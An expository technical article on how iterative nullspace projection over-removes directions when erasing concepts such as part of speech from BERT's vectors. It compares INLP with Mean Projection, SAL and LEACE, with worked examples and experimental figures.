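# Overremoval and collateral damage in iterative nullspace projection

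## What is iterative nullspace projection, and how does amnesic probing use it?

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) is a method for erasing a concept, such as gender or part of speech, from the vectors that a neural network computes. It trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, deletes the directions that the classifier relies on, and repeats this with new classifiers until one does no better than guessing. Researchers use INLP to remove sensitive attributes from data and to study language models. In amnesic probing, they erase a concept, run the model on the edited vectors and measure how its behaviour changes. Both uses require an erasure that removes the concept and little else. INLP tends to delete many more directions than the concept requires (overremoval), which can also remove other information (collateral damage). Most of the experiments on this problem date from 2020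 to 2023 and use BERT, a language model that Google researchers introduced in 2018.

### Encoded or used?

BERT learned by filling in hidden words. For each word in a sentence, it computes a vector, which is a list of 768 numbers in the base version. An output layer turns that vector into a probability for every word in the vocabulary. Nobody assigned meanings to the 768 numbers, so researchers find out what information they contain by training a probe, a small classifier that takes the vector as input and predicts some property of the word, such as whether it is a noun or a verb. A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the 768 numbers for each class and picks the class with the highest sum. Its accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline, usually the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always guessing the most common class.

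Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, trained linear probes on BERT-base for six properties. Three of them recur in most of the later work:

| Labels | Classes | Majority baseline | Linear probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| c-pos (coarse part of speech) | 12 | 31.76% | 92.34% |
| f-pos (fine part of speech) | 45 | 13.22% | 89.50% |
| dep (dependency label, the word's grammatical role) | 41 | 11.44% | 76.00% |

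BERT's vectors hold a good deal of grammatical information, but the probe can't show whether BERT uses any of it to predict words, because the probe is not part of BERT. A vector may carry information that no later computation uses, such as leftovers from earlier processing, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out. Worse, Hewitt and Liang showed in 2019 that a probe can beat chance even when the labels are linguistically meaningless noise.

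Elazar and colleagues proposed intervening on the model. If BERT relies on part of speech to predict words, removing that information should make its predictions worse. If the predictions don't get worse, part of speech was not contributing much. The second inference is less certain than the first, because the model may store the same information elsewhere or reach the same prediction another way. Both inferences require a way to remove the information.

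### Projection, with numbers

Suppose the vectors had only two numbers each, and a probe that distinguishes nouns from verbs had learned the weights w = (0.6, 0.8). It scores a vector x by the dot product w·x = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ and predicts "noun" when the score is positive. A noun at (2, 1) scores 2.0, and a verb at (−1, −2) scores −2.2.

To make this probe useless, subtract from every vector its component along w:

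Px = x − (w·x)w, or as a matrix, P = I − wwᵀ

(This form assumes that w has length 1, as it does here.) The noun moves to (0.8, −0.6) and the verb to (0.32, −0.24), and the probe now scores both exactly zero. The nullspace of w is the set of all vectors that score zero, which in two dimensions is the line through the origin at right angles to w. P is the orthogonal projection onto that line, which moves each vector to the nearest point on it. The rank of the data, the number of independent directions along which the vectors vary, has fallen from two to one.

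The old probe no longer works, but the vectors may well still encode the concept. The noun is now at 1.0 along the line and the verb at 0.4. If other nouns and verbs cluster around the same two points, a new probe with its threshold at 0.7 will separate them again. A second projection would make that probe fail too, but it would also reduce every vector to zero, erasing any other information stored in the two numbers.

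The same thing happens in trained networks. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, deleted a single probe direction from small sequence models trained on tasks such as tracking bracket depth, then fitted a new probe to the edited vectors. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's. Jiang attributes this to redundancy. If a model stores a value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe uses the first copy, deleting that copy leaves (0, y), and a new probe can use the second.

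### The INLP algorithm

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced INLP in *Null It Out* to remove these remaining copies. They wanted to make classifiers fairer, for example by keeping one that sorts biographies by profession from using the subject's gender. They aimed for linear guarding, meaning that no linear classifier predicts the concept better than a constant guess. Elazar and colleagues ran the following version of the algorithm on BERT.

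1. Train a linear support vector machine (SVM), a standard linear classifier, to predict the concept from the vectors. Take its weight matrix W, which has one row of weights per class.
2. Compute the projection P onto the nullspace of W, the set of vectors to which every row of W gives a score of zero.
3. Apply P to all the vectors.
4. Train a new SVM on the projected vectors and measure its accuracy on held-out data.
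5. If that accuracy is within one percentage point of the majority baseline, stop. Otherwise add the new weights to the ones already collected, and project onto the vectors to which all of them give zero.

The result is one matrix, which anyone can apply to new vectors with a single multiplication. Ravfogel and colleagues proved, for two classes, that under suitable training conditions each round's weights are at right angles to all the earlier ones, so the product of the projections is also a projection. Real training may not meet those conditions, and the product might then not be a projection, so their code recomputes the shared nullspace of all the classifiers at every round.

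Two properties of orthogonal projection suggest that the damage should be small. It moves each vector no farther than any other projection onto the same nullspace would. It also changes the distance between two vectors by at most the difference in their scores along the deleted direction, so two words with the same gender score stay exactly as far apart as they were. But this bound covers only one direction at a time, and the algorithm may delete hundreds.

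The first test, on static word vectors, used a fixed 35 rounds instead of a stopping rule. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%. A small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%, but this does not count against INLP, which is designed to guard only against linear classifiers.

How much a round removes depends on the number of classes. With two classes, the classifier needs only one weight vector, so each round removes one direction. For example, *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) ran INLP on benchmark scores instead of a network's internal vectors. Each of the 76 test prompts had 16 scores from successive training checkpoints of one model, and the concept was whether the prompt's wording was overtly harmful. Four rounds removed four directions out of 16 and lowered accuracy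 from 75% to 51.3%.

With k classes, the SVM learns a separate weight vector for each class against all the rest, so W has k rows. Setting all k scores to zero means removing up to k directions. The number can be lower because a row that is a linear combination of other rows adds no new direction; Jiang, for instance, counts k − 1 directions for a probe with k classes. Still, one round removes about 12 directions on c-pos and about 41 on dep, whether or not removing the concept requires that many.

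Elazar and colleagues needed 18 rounds of INLP to erase dep from BERT's vectors, for a total of 738 directions in a 768-dimensional space. In a second version of the experiment, they ran 20 rounds and reported 820 directions, more than the space has. The 820 is a nominal count of the weight vectors that INLP projected out, including those that depend linearly on others, so the true loss of rank must be smaller.

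### The amnesic probing protocol

Elazar and colleagues trained INLP on the vectors of 100,000 random words from labelled English text. They then took BERT's final-layer vector for each test word, multiplied it by P and passed the result to the output layer. They didn't modify BERT itself, so any change in its predictions had to come from the projection.

A linear method suits the final layer because, in Elazar and colleagues' set-up, only a linear map to the vocabulary follows it. Ravfogel and colleagues had argued that a linear layer cannot use a concept that is linearly guarded in its input. Earlier layers are harder because the nonlinear layers above them can rebuild the erased concept. When Elazar and colleagues erased c-pos from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points of accuracy.

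The experiment has two conditions. In the unmasked condition, BERT receives the whole sentence, including the word whose vector the experimenters edit, so predicting the word mostly means reproducing it. BERT's accuracy before any edit is 94.12%. People usually extract vectors from BERT for other purposes this way. In the masked condition, a placeholder hides the word and BERT must predict it from the context, as it did in training. Its accuracy before any edit is then 56.98%.

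The first of their two measures is word-prediction accuracy, the share of words for which BERT's top guess is correct. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between BERT's probabilities before the edit, p, and after it, q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)], summed over every word v in the vocabulary

The divergence is zero when the edit leaves the model's predicted probabilities unchanged, and it can rise even when accuracy stays the same. For example, if the vocabulary has two words and the edit lowers the probability of the right word from 0.9 to 0.6, that word is still the top guess, so accuracy does not change, but the divergence rises from 0 to about 0.23 (with natural logarithms).

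In the unmasked condition, erasing c-pos reduced word accuracy to 61.92%. Erasing the labels for where a phrase begins did not reduce accuracy, even though a probe could predict those labels 85% of the time. Elazar and colleagues concluded that BERT uses part of speech but not phrase boundaries at this point in the network.

A drop in accuracy is ambiguous, though, because almost any large change to the vectors could cause one. So the protocol includes two controls.

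The random-direction control removes as many randomly chosen directions as INLP removed and measures word prediction again. If the random edit does at least as much damage as INLP, Elazar and colleagues conclude there is no evidence that BERT uses the concept.

The selectivity control attaches a short learned code for the correct label to each edited vector, retrains the output layer and checks whether performance returns. If it does, the missing label is enough to explain the damage. Otherwise, the edit also removed other information.

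### The worry about the edit

Amnesic probing depends on the edit being precise. An SVM will use any feature that helps it predict the label, including features that are only correlated with the concept. Elazar and colleagues give the example of a word's position in the sentence, which correlates somewhat with its grammatical role. If INLP removes the directions that encode position, BERT may predict worse because it has lost position, while the experimenter attributes the drop to grammar. Each further round adds to this risk because it removes more directions from vectors that have already lost the most obvious traces of the concept. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the BERT experiments for c-pos, f-pos and dep in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. They write that with an imprecise method, it is impossible to tell whether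 the drop comes from losing the concept or from losing something else. Elazar and colleagues had also urged caution about causal interpretations, because what INLP removes only approximates the abstract property.

### Continued use

Methods that remove less have existed for several years. Mean Projection (MP), from 2022, projects out the differences between class means in one step. LEACE, from 2023, is a closed-form edit that achieves linear guarding with the smallest mean squared change to the vectors. Many researchers still seem unaware of these methods. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues searched Google Scholar for papers since 2024 that mention neither MP nor LEACE, and found 125 citations of INLP and 59 of amnesic probing. Some of the citing papers, though not all, run the method they cite.

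Papers from 2026 still treat INLP and amnesic probing as current methods. In *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe INLP as a common next step after probing, but warn against reading its number of rounds as the number of dimensions a concept has. In a November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues recommend amnesic probing as one way to test whether a model depends on what a probe finds, but caution that the erasure may leave some of the concept behind or affect other concepts.

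Jiang's June 2026 paper goes further and uses INLP to remedy deleting too little. Jiang found that removing one direction leaves the information in place, so the paper runs INLP inside working models and compares the damage with that from removing random subspaces of the same size. In two pretrained models, INLP reduced task accuracy by 71% and 89% relative to its starting value, while the random edits reduced it by less than 3%.

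## How many directions does a concept such as part of speech need?

Deleting one probe direction usually leaves a concept readable, while INLP may delete hundreds. A theorem in *LEACE* (2023), by Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, implies that linearly guarding a concept with K classes requires deleting at most K − 1 directions. The 12 coarse part-of-speech tags therefore need no more than 11 of BERT's 768 directions.

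### Equal class means

Average the vectors of all nouns, then those of all verbs, and so on for every class. Belrose and colleagues proved that a set of vectors achieves linear guarding if and only if these class means are all equal. Equivalently, the cross-covariance matrix Σ_XZ, which records how each number in the vector varies together with each label, must be zero. Its column for class j is

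p_j (μ_j − μ)

where p_j is the share of words in class j, μ_j is their mean vector and μ is the mean of all the vectors. All the columns are zero exactly when every class mean equals μ.

The proof that a linear classifier cannot do better than a constant guess when all classes have the same mean uses Jensen's inequality, which says that under a convex loss, the average loss over several predictions is at least the loss of their average. For example, with squared error and a target of 1, predictions of 0 and 2 have an average loss of 1, but their average has a loss of 0. For any linear predictor b + Wx, the average prediction within class j is b + Wμ_j, where μ_j is the class mean, so the average loss within that class is at least the loss of predicting b + Wμ_j. If every class mean equals μ, the average prediction is b + Wμ for every class, which is a constant guess. So no linear predictor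 achieves a lower loss than the best constant.

Conversely, if one class mean differs from the rest, the best constant guess is not optimal, because adding a small weight along the difference lowers the cross-entropy, the loss that logistic regression minimises.

"Better than a constant guess" here means a lower convex loss, the kind that logistic regression and SVMs minimise in training, not higher accuracy. Suppose half the words are nouns, split evenly between −1 and 1, and the other half are verbs at 0. Both class means are 0, yet the rule "noun if above 0.5" is right 75% of the time. On a convex loss, this rule does no better than a constant guess because it makes large errors on the nouns at −1. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly warns that a linear score can have an AUROC other than 0.5, which is chance, even when the class means are equal. AUROC is the probability that a score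 ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other.

### From means to directions

An edit that replaces x with Px + b turns the cross-covariance into PΣ_XZ, so it achieves linear guarding exactly when P sends every column of Σ_XZ to zero. The K columns add up to zero because the class means, weighted by class size, average to μ. The columns therefore span at most K − 1 directions. Deleting the directions they span is enough, and no edit that deletes fewer can send all the columns to zero. The minimum guarding rank is therefore the rank of Σ_XZ.

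Take three equally common classes and vectors of three numbers:

| Class | Mean | Difference from the overall mean (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | (3, 0, 1) | (2, −1, 0) |
| Verb | (0, 3, 1) | (−1, 2, 0) |
| Adjective | (0, 0, 1) | (−1, −1, 0) |

The three differences add up to zero and lie in the plane of the first two coordinates. Deleting that plane moves every class mean to (0, 0, 1) and leaves the third coordinate unchanged, whatever it encodes. Deleting only the line from the noun mean to the verb mean would not be enough, because nouns and verbs would then share the mean (1.5, 1.5, 1) but adjectives would stay at (0, 0, 1). If the adjective mean had been at (1.5, 1.5, 1), deleting that one line would have been enough, which is why K − 1 is an upper limit on the number of directions needed.

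For the labels in the BERT experiments, the limit is 11 directions for c-pos, 44 for f-pos and 40 for dep. Belrose and colleagues used a different tag set, with 18 part-of-speech tags. Their edit lowered the rank of BERT's vectors by 17, compared with 360 for INLP.

### One-step methods

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, proposed Mean Projection (MP) as a replacement for INLP's repeated rounds. For two classes, it projects out the difference between their means:

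w = μ₁ − μ₂

x ↦ x − [(w·x) / (w·w)] w

In the earlier two-number example, the noun was at (2, 1) and the verb at (−1, −2), and deleting the direction of the probe's weights, (0.6, 0.8), left them separable. If these two points are the class means, MP deletes the direction (3, 3) instead, and both land on (0.5, −0.5). MP needs only one projection here, while using the probe's weights would take two, and it leaves one dimension intact.

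With K classes, MP needs K − 1 differences between class means. For static word vectors in three classes (feminine, masculine and neutral), Haghighatkhah and colleagues used two differences, neutral minus feminine and neutral minus masculine. Removing these lowered linear classification accuracy to about 34%, compared with 33% for chance. INLP took 12 rounds to reach that level.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues instead subtracted from each class mean the mean of all the remaining classes, which gives 12 vectors for c-pos. These vectors still span only 11 dimensions. If μ_rest is the mean of all words outside class i, then

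μ_i − μ_rest = (μ_i − μ) / (1 − p_i)

Each vector is thus a rescaled column of Σ_XZ, and the columns span at most 11 directions. The 12 is a nominal direction count.

Spectral Attribute Removal (SAL) starts from the cross-covariance matrix itself. Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, applied singular value decomposition to it, which finds directions in the vector space and sorts them by how strongly they covary with the labels. If the columns of U_k are the top k of these directions, SAL computes

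x ↦ x − U_k U_kᵀ x

Setting k to the rank of Σ_XZ achieves linear guarding, and the result is then the same orthogonal projection as MP's.

However, SAL needed two directions for two classes in Shao and colleagues' test on gender in static word vectors. Deleting one direction left a linear classifier at 100% accuracy, and deleting the second lowered it to 50.2%. This is probably because the vectors were not centred. Without subtracting the overall mean, the column for class j becomes p_jμ_j, and two class means generally span two directions even though their difference spans one.

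LEACE deletes the same directions but moves the vectors less. Its formula is

x ↦ x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

The matrix W whitens the data, rescaling and rotating the vectors so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated. P is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of WΣ_XZ, which are the directions that covary with the labels after whitening. W⁺ reverses the whitening. LEACE finds the part of the whitened vector that covaries with the labels, converts it back to the original coordinates and subtracts it. Belrose and colleagues proved that no affine edit that achieves linear guarding has a smaller mean squared change.

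This may seem to conflict with the fact that an orthogonal projection moves each vector to the nearest point of the subspace it projects onto. But linear guarding determines only which directions an edit must delete. It leaves open which subspace the vectors land on, and an oblique projection, which moves vectors at a slant, may land on a closer one. Belrose and colleagues give an example in which the first number is unrelated to the label and the second is the sum of the first number and the label:

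| Label | Original vector | After orthogonal projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| −1 | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

Orthogonal projection and LEACE both delete one direction and make the two classes identical. The projection sets the second number to zero, including the part unrelated to the label. LEACE restores that part from the first number, so its mean squared change is 1, compared with 2 for the projection.

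The edited vectors contain the same information either way, since (1, 1) can be computed from (1, 0) and vice versa, so a classifier retrained on them would gain nothing from LEACE's smaller change. The smaller change helps when a fixed computation follows the edit, as in amnesic probing, because the vectors stay closer to those the output layer was trained on.

Unlike an orthogonal projection, an oblique projection can lengthen vectors. When Belrose and colleagues first applied LEACE at every layer of some models, the vectors grew until the models produced no valid numbers. They solved this by mixing in some of SAL's projection wherever LEACE increased the total variance. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) uses the freedom to choose where vectors land to preserve the covariance between the vectors and the labels of a chosen task while removing the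 concept.

### What linear guarding leaves out

Eleven directions are enough to guard c-pos against linear classifiers, but a nonlinear classifier may still recover the tags. For example, if nouns lie at −1 and 1 and verbs at 0, the absolute value identifies every noun. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) tested 13 language models for information that remains recoverable in this way. They erased sycophancy, gender and safety labels with LEACE, then trained a small neural network on the edited vectors. The network beat the majority baseline by 18 to 19 percentage points on average.

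Deleting more linear directions does not reliably solve the problem. In the same experiments, INLP left 14 to 16 points. On static word vectors, though, Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that a small network recovered gender with 81.6% accuracy after a single MP step, against 85.0% after 35 rounds of INLP. Shao and colleagues extended SAL to nonlinear traces with kernels, which compare vectors in a richer feature space. Belrose and colleagues caution that edits fitted with one kernel have not generalised well to others.

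Later layers can also rebuild a concept that was erased in earlier ones, as Elazar and colleagues saw with c-pos. Belrose and colleagues therefore fit LEACE one layer at a time. They erase the concept at the first layer, run the edited vectors through to the next, fit a new edit there, and continue to the top. Fitting all the edits in advance on the unedited model might not work, because each edit changes the vectors that later layers receive. The K − 1 limit applies to each layer separately.

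The theorem also assumes that the means are exact. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) distinguishes guarding a finite dataset from guarding the population it came from, and the two can differ greatly. Jin and colleagues simulated vectors with 1,024 independent coordinates and let the label depend on the sign of just one, so deleting that one direction is enough. They applied MP with means estimated from a sample, then trained a new classifier on other examples. The new classifier reached an AUROC of 0.881 when the means came from 100 examples and 0.572 when they came from 8,000. Deleting the true coordinate gave 0.499. Training the new classifier on the sample that supplied the means would hide this error, because MP makes the means in that sample equal.

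MP is also sensitive to outliers. A few extreme points can pull a class mean away from most of its members, and equalising the means may then leave most of the two classes separable. Haghighatkhah and colleagues also devised a version that uses a multidimensional median, which limits this effect, but it takes a lot of computation in hundreds of dimensions, and they recommend MP in practice.

### Do concepts span hundreds of directions?

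Ravfogel and colleagues took a different view when they introduced INLP, describing gender in word vectors as "spanned by dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions", which would make many rounds unavoidable. They inferred this because new classifiers could still predict gender after each projection. They also compared INLP with deleting ten directions chosen by hand, such as "woman" minus "man" and "she" minus "he". A linear classifier still scored 80.7% after the hand-picked deletions, but only 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP. They concluded that word vectors encode gender in many subtle ways that people would not think of.

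The comparison shows that directions learned from data work better than hand-picked ones, but not that ten are necessary. The difference between "woman" and "man" is a poor estimate of the difference between the means of thousands of feminine and masculine words. When Haghighatkhah and colleagues removed that mean difference from the same kind of vectors, accuracy on the two classes fell to 50.6% in one step.

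"Spanned" is correct in the sense that a classifier can read the concept along many directions. Jiang's example of a value stored twice can be extended to all 768 coordinates, (y, y, …, y). The coordinates are orthogonal and each predicts y perfectly, so someone who deletes them one at a time will count 768 directions. But the class means differ only along (1, 1, …, 1), and deleting that one direction sets every copy to zero. A concept with K classes can therefore be readable along as many directions as the space has dimensions, even though an edit never has to delete more than K − 1.

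A stricter goal can require dozens of directions. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that even when a classifier cannot recover gender across a whole dataset, it may still recover it among nurses, for example. Preventing this requires equalising the feminine and masculine means within every profession, and each profession can add a direction. Their biography data covers 28 professions, so at most 28 directions would suffice for this goal, but they ran 300 rounds of INLP on BERT's vectors.

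## Why does INLP remove more than the minimum?

INLP has deleted between 240 and 900 directions from BERT's vectors to erase grammatical labels, although erasing them requires deleting at most 11 to 44. The table lists the nominal direction count for each experiment and, where the researchers measured it, how much the rank of the data fell. Dividing the nominal count by the number of classes gives the number of rounds.

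| Experiment | Labels | Classes | Rounds | Nominal direction count | Measured rank drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elazar and colleagues, unmasked | dep | 41 | 18 | 738 | – |
| | f-pos | 45 | 13 | 585 | – |
| | c-pos | 12 | 22 | 264 | – |
| The same, masked | dep | 41 | 20 | 820 | – |
| | f-pos | 45 | 15 | 675 | – |
| | c-pos | 12 | 20 | 240 | – |
| Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, unmasked | dep | 41 | 19 | 779 | 629 |
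| | f-pos | 45 | 17 | 765 | 617 |
| | c-pos | 12 | 20 | 240 | 198 |
| The same, masked | dep | 41 | 18 | 738 | 425 |
| | f-pos | 45 | 20 | 900 | 440 |
| | c-pos | 12 | 20 | 240 | 210 |
| *LEACE* paper, unmasked | part of speech | 18 | 20 | 360 | 360, probably nominal |

Elazar and colleagues assumed, without measuring, that each round lowers the rank by the number of labels. In Dobrzeniecka and colleagues' 2025 reproduction, the rank always fell by less than this assumption predicts, and for masked f-pos by less than half as much. The 360 in the *LEACE* paper equals 20 rounds times 18 tags, so it may also have been calculated rather than measured. Still, even the smallest measured drop, 198 for c-pos, is 18 times the 11 directions that linear guarding requires.

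Labels with only two classes give a cleaner comparison, because each round then deletes a single direction. Deleting one direction is enough to erase either the label for where a phrase begins or the label for where it ends. Elazar and colleagues deleted 36 directions for phrase beginnings in the unmasked condition and 35 in the masked one. For phrase endings, they deleted 22 in the unmasked condition and 52 in the masked one.

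Most of the directions INLP removes must be poorly chosen, so running too many rounds can't fully explain the overremoval. In the *LEACE* paper, a classifier could still predict part of speech better than the majority baseline after 20 rounds of INLP, whereas LEACE prevented this by removing 17 directions.

### Classifier weights and class means

Linear guarding requires deleting the differences between the class means. INLP deletes classifier weights, which usually point in other directions. For two classes, a classifier fitted by least squares has weights proportional to

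Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the vectors and μ₁ and μ₂ are the class means. The inverse covariance appears because a good classifier cancels noise. Suppose one coordinate holds the concept plus noise, and another holds the same noise alone. The second coordinate says nothing about the concept by itself, but subtracting it from the first recovers the concept exactly. The classifier therefore puts weight on both coordinates, even though the class means differ only in the first.

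Jin and colleagues (2026) built their main example this way. Let S and N be independent random numbers, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The label is the sign of S, and the vector is

X = (S + aN, N)

With a = 1, the classifier's weights are proportional to (1, −1), which recovers S. The difference between the class means points along (1, 0), because N has the same average in both classes. The table shows how two rounds of INLP change the vector, compared with deleting the mean difference.

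| Edit | Vector | Class means |
|---|---|---|
| None | (S + N, N) | (0.80, 0) and (−0.80, 0) |
| Delete the weights (1, −1) | (S/2 + N, S/2 + N) | (0.40, 0.40) and (−0.40, −0.40) |
| Delete the next weights, (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) for both |
| Delete the mean difference (1, 0) instead | (0, N) | (0, 0) for both |

The first round leaves half of S in each coordinate. A new linear predictor of the label still has an R² of 0.13, down from 0.64, which is enough to classify about 65% of the examples correctly, so INLP runs a second round. Only one direction is left by then, and deleting it removes N as well. Deleting (1, 0) at the start would have removed all of S and kept N intact.

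In general, one round is enough only if the weights and the mean difference are parallel, which happens when Σ merely rescales the mean difference without turning it. In this example, that requires a = 0. For other values, Jin and colleagues give the share of the label's variance that a linear predictor can still explain after the first round:

R² = (2/π)a² / [a² + (a² + 1 + λ)²]

Here λ is the strength of a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights, and the results above use λ = 0. Without a penalty, the residue is largest at a = 1 and falls to about 0.006 at a = 0.1, so a practical stopping rule might well stop after one round. A strong penalty also reduces the residue, because it makes the classifier worse at cancelling noise and so moves its weights closer to the direction of the mean difference. The weights are proportional to (1 + λ, −a), so at a = 1 and λ = 10 they point along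 (11, −1), and the residue is only about 0.004.

### Changing the coordinates

The vectors (S + N, N) and (S, N) contain the same information, since subtracting the second coordinate from the first converts one into the other. Any linear prediction from one is also possible from the other, and both have a minimum guarding rank of one. But INLP needs two rounds on (S + N, N) and only one on (S, N), so the number of directions it deletes depends on how the network arranges its coordinates as well as on the concept.

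Jin and colleagues proved that the count is one for a = 0 and two for every other a, however small. The theorem assumes least-squares classifiers with any finite ridge penalty and unlimited data. It also assumes a version of INLP that makes each new direction orthogonal to the earlier ones and stops only when the fitted weights are exactly zero.

A companion theorem covers targets with several numbers. If S and N each have r numbers and the classifier predicts all of S at once, INLP removes r dimensions when a = 0 and all 2r dimensions of the space otherwise. The minimum is r in both cases. The proof assumes that the classifier is fit by unpenalised least squares and that INLP continues until no covariance with the target remains.

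Stretching the coordinates unevenly can also more than double the number of directions deleted. In a simulation, Jin and colleagues started with eight independent coordinates, two of which determined the target, and deleted one direction at a time. When they only rotated the coordinates, two deletions were enough. They then applied 200 random invertible maps that stretched some directions more than others, by factors of 3, 10, 100 or 1,000. Each of these runs deleted all eight directions, even at a factor of 3.

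INLP can remove the whole space. If each direction it removes is slightly off target, the removed directions may not span all the directions that covary with the labels until they span the entire space.

These results assume unlimited data and exact stopping, so Jin and colleagues also tested a version with finite data and an ordinary optimiser. They copied the procedure of a 2026 study by Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, who had trained successive probes on video models and found tens of directions. That study concluded that the models spread physical variables over many dimensions. In Jin and colleagues' test, the target was an angle, represented by its sine and cosine, and the vectors had four coordinates. With 4,000 examples and a = 0, all 20 runs stopped after one round. At a = 0.25 they also stopped after one, because the residue was too small to pass the threshold. At a = 1, every run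 continued for at least three rounds, and the average was 5.75 out of a maximum of eight.

Each round projected out two weight vectors, so the average run nominally removed 11 or 12 directions from a four-dimensional space. The edited vectors still had a rank of about two. This procedure multiplies successive projections together, so a later projection can restore part of what an earlier one removed if their directions are not at right angles. INLP's own code avoids this by recomputing the shared nullspace.

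The effect also appears in a trained network. Jin and colleagues trained classifiers on vectors from V-JEPA2, a video model, to tell whether a hand in an image was touching an object. Ten deletions lowered the AUROC from 0.822 to 0.665 in the original coordinates, but only to 0.776 after maps that stretched some directions ten times as much as others. The AUROC stayed higher with stretching in all 25 comparisons, each with a newly trained classifier. Rotation alone made no difference. In a separate test, rescaling every coordinate to equal variance, a common preprocessing step, did not remove the effect.

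One remedy is to define right angles using the data's covariance, which changes along with the coordinates. This is equivalent to whitening the vectors before INLP starts. In whitened coordinates Σ is the identity, so a least-squares classifier's weights are parallel to the mean difference. With this change, INLP needed two deletions in every trial of the eight-coordinate simulation. Jin and colleagues proved that the whole sequence of edits is then the same in any coordinates, if the procedure fixes the covariance before the first edit and converts the classifier's penalty consistently. They caution that covariance is a convenient choice of geometry, and that there is no particular reason to think it reflects meaning.

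The same mismatch probably accounts for much of the overremoval in BERT, whose coordinates are correlated and vary by different amounts. However, the theorems cover least squares, while the BERT experiments used other linear classifiers and inexact stopping rules. None of those experiments measured the angle between INLP's weights and the differences between class means.

### Points near the boundary

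An SVM's weights can also be a poor choice of direction to remove. An SVM chooses the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes, so its weights depend mainly on the points closest to that boundary, while a class mean depends on every point. Haghighatkhah and colleagues illustrate this with two datasets whose classes have the same outlines but different interiors. The SVM learns the same weights for both. Removing that direction mixes the classes well when the points are evenly spread, but when they bunch together inside the outlines, a new classifier can still separate most of them. The removal guarantees only that no linear classifier separates the classes perfectly.

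An SVM's weights can point in a very different direction from the mean difference. Suppose half the nouns are at (1, 0.5) and half at (3, −2), and the verbs are at the mirror-image points (−1, −0.5) and (−3, 2). The points at (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5) are closest to the boundary, so the SVM's weights are proportional to (1, 0.5). The mean difference is (4, −1.5), whose second coordinate has the opposite sign. Removing the weight direction moves the near points of both classes to the origin, but moves the far nouns to (1.4, −2.8) and the far verbs to (−1.4, 2.8). A new classifier can still be right 75% of the time.

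The first coordinate alone separates these nouns and verbs perfectly, so using the second doesn't make the SVM more accurate. The SVM still uses the second coordinate because doing so widens the margin. Among the near points, nouns have a higher second coordinate than verbs, so giving it some weight increases the distance from the boundary to the nearest point from 1 to about 1.12. The far points end up closer to the boundary than before, but still farther from it than the near points.

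Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can use other features even under conditions that should favour one that uses only the concept. They assumed that the concept and all other features occupy separate coordinates, that the data are centred, and that the concept's coordinates suffice for perfect classification. If the other features also separate the points nearest the boundary, a maximum-margin classifier gives those features nonzero weight. Logistic regression has the same problem, since on separable data, under mild conditions, it approaches the maximum-margin solution if trained long enough.

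BERT's word classes overlap, so misclassified points also influence the weights. Haghighatkhah and colleagues argue that when few points are misclassified, most interior points still have no influence.

### When the rounds end

The projection step itself doesn't limit the damage. Kumar and colleagues show that each projection along a new direction shortens the vectors, and that enough projections can reduce them to zero. How much of the vectors remains therefore depends on when INLP stops.

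Elazar and colleagues stop INLP when accuracy is within one percentage point of the majority baseline. This can require removing more than linear guarding does, because linear guarding still allows some accuracy above that baseline. In Dobrzeniecka and colleagues' unmasked experiment, a new probe scored 14.33% on dep after Mean Projection, against a baseline of 11.44%, and 16.66% on f-pos, against 13.22%. Neither edit would have been complete under INLP's stopping rule. INLP pushed accuracy below the baseline on both, to 9.73% and 10.79%. Some of the accuracy left after Mean Projection may instead come from errors in the estimated means, and the published figures aren't enough to separate the two causes.

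INLP needs many rounds to remove the last few points of accuracy. In Haghighatkhah and colleagues' three-class gender test, the first six of INLP's 12 rounds brought accuracy down to 39.9%, and the other six lowered it only to 34.9%.

With small samples, INLP can stop too late or too early. In Jin and colleagues' test with the angle, one round is enough when a = 0, but 9 of the 20 runs with 500 examples went on to a second round. None did with 1,000 examples. At a = 1, where the first round leaves part of the target behind, 5 of 20 runs with 1,000 examples stopped after that round, while all of the runs with 4,000 examples continued.

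Each additional round on f-pos adds 45 weight vectors to the nominal count, so a small change in when INLP stops can greatly change the edit. Elazar and colleagues needed 13 rounds to erase f-pos from unmasked BERT. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues needed 17, or 180 more vectors, and attribute the difference largely to random seeds and initial weights. Their reproduction took fewer rounds than the original for unmasked c-pos (20 instead of 22) and masked dep (18 instead of 20). They report a single run of each experiment and say that repeated runs gave similar results, but they give no figures for how much the number of rounds varied.

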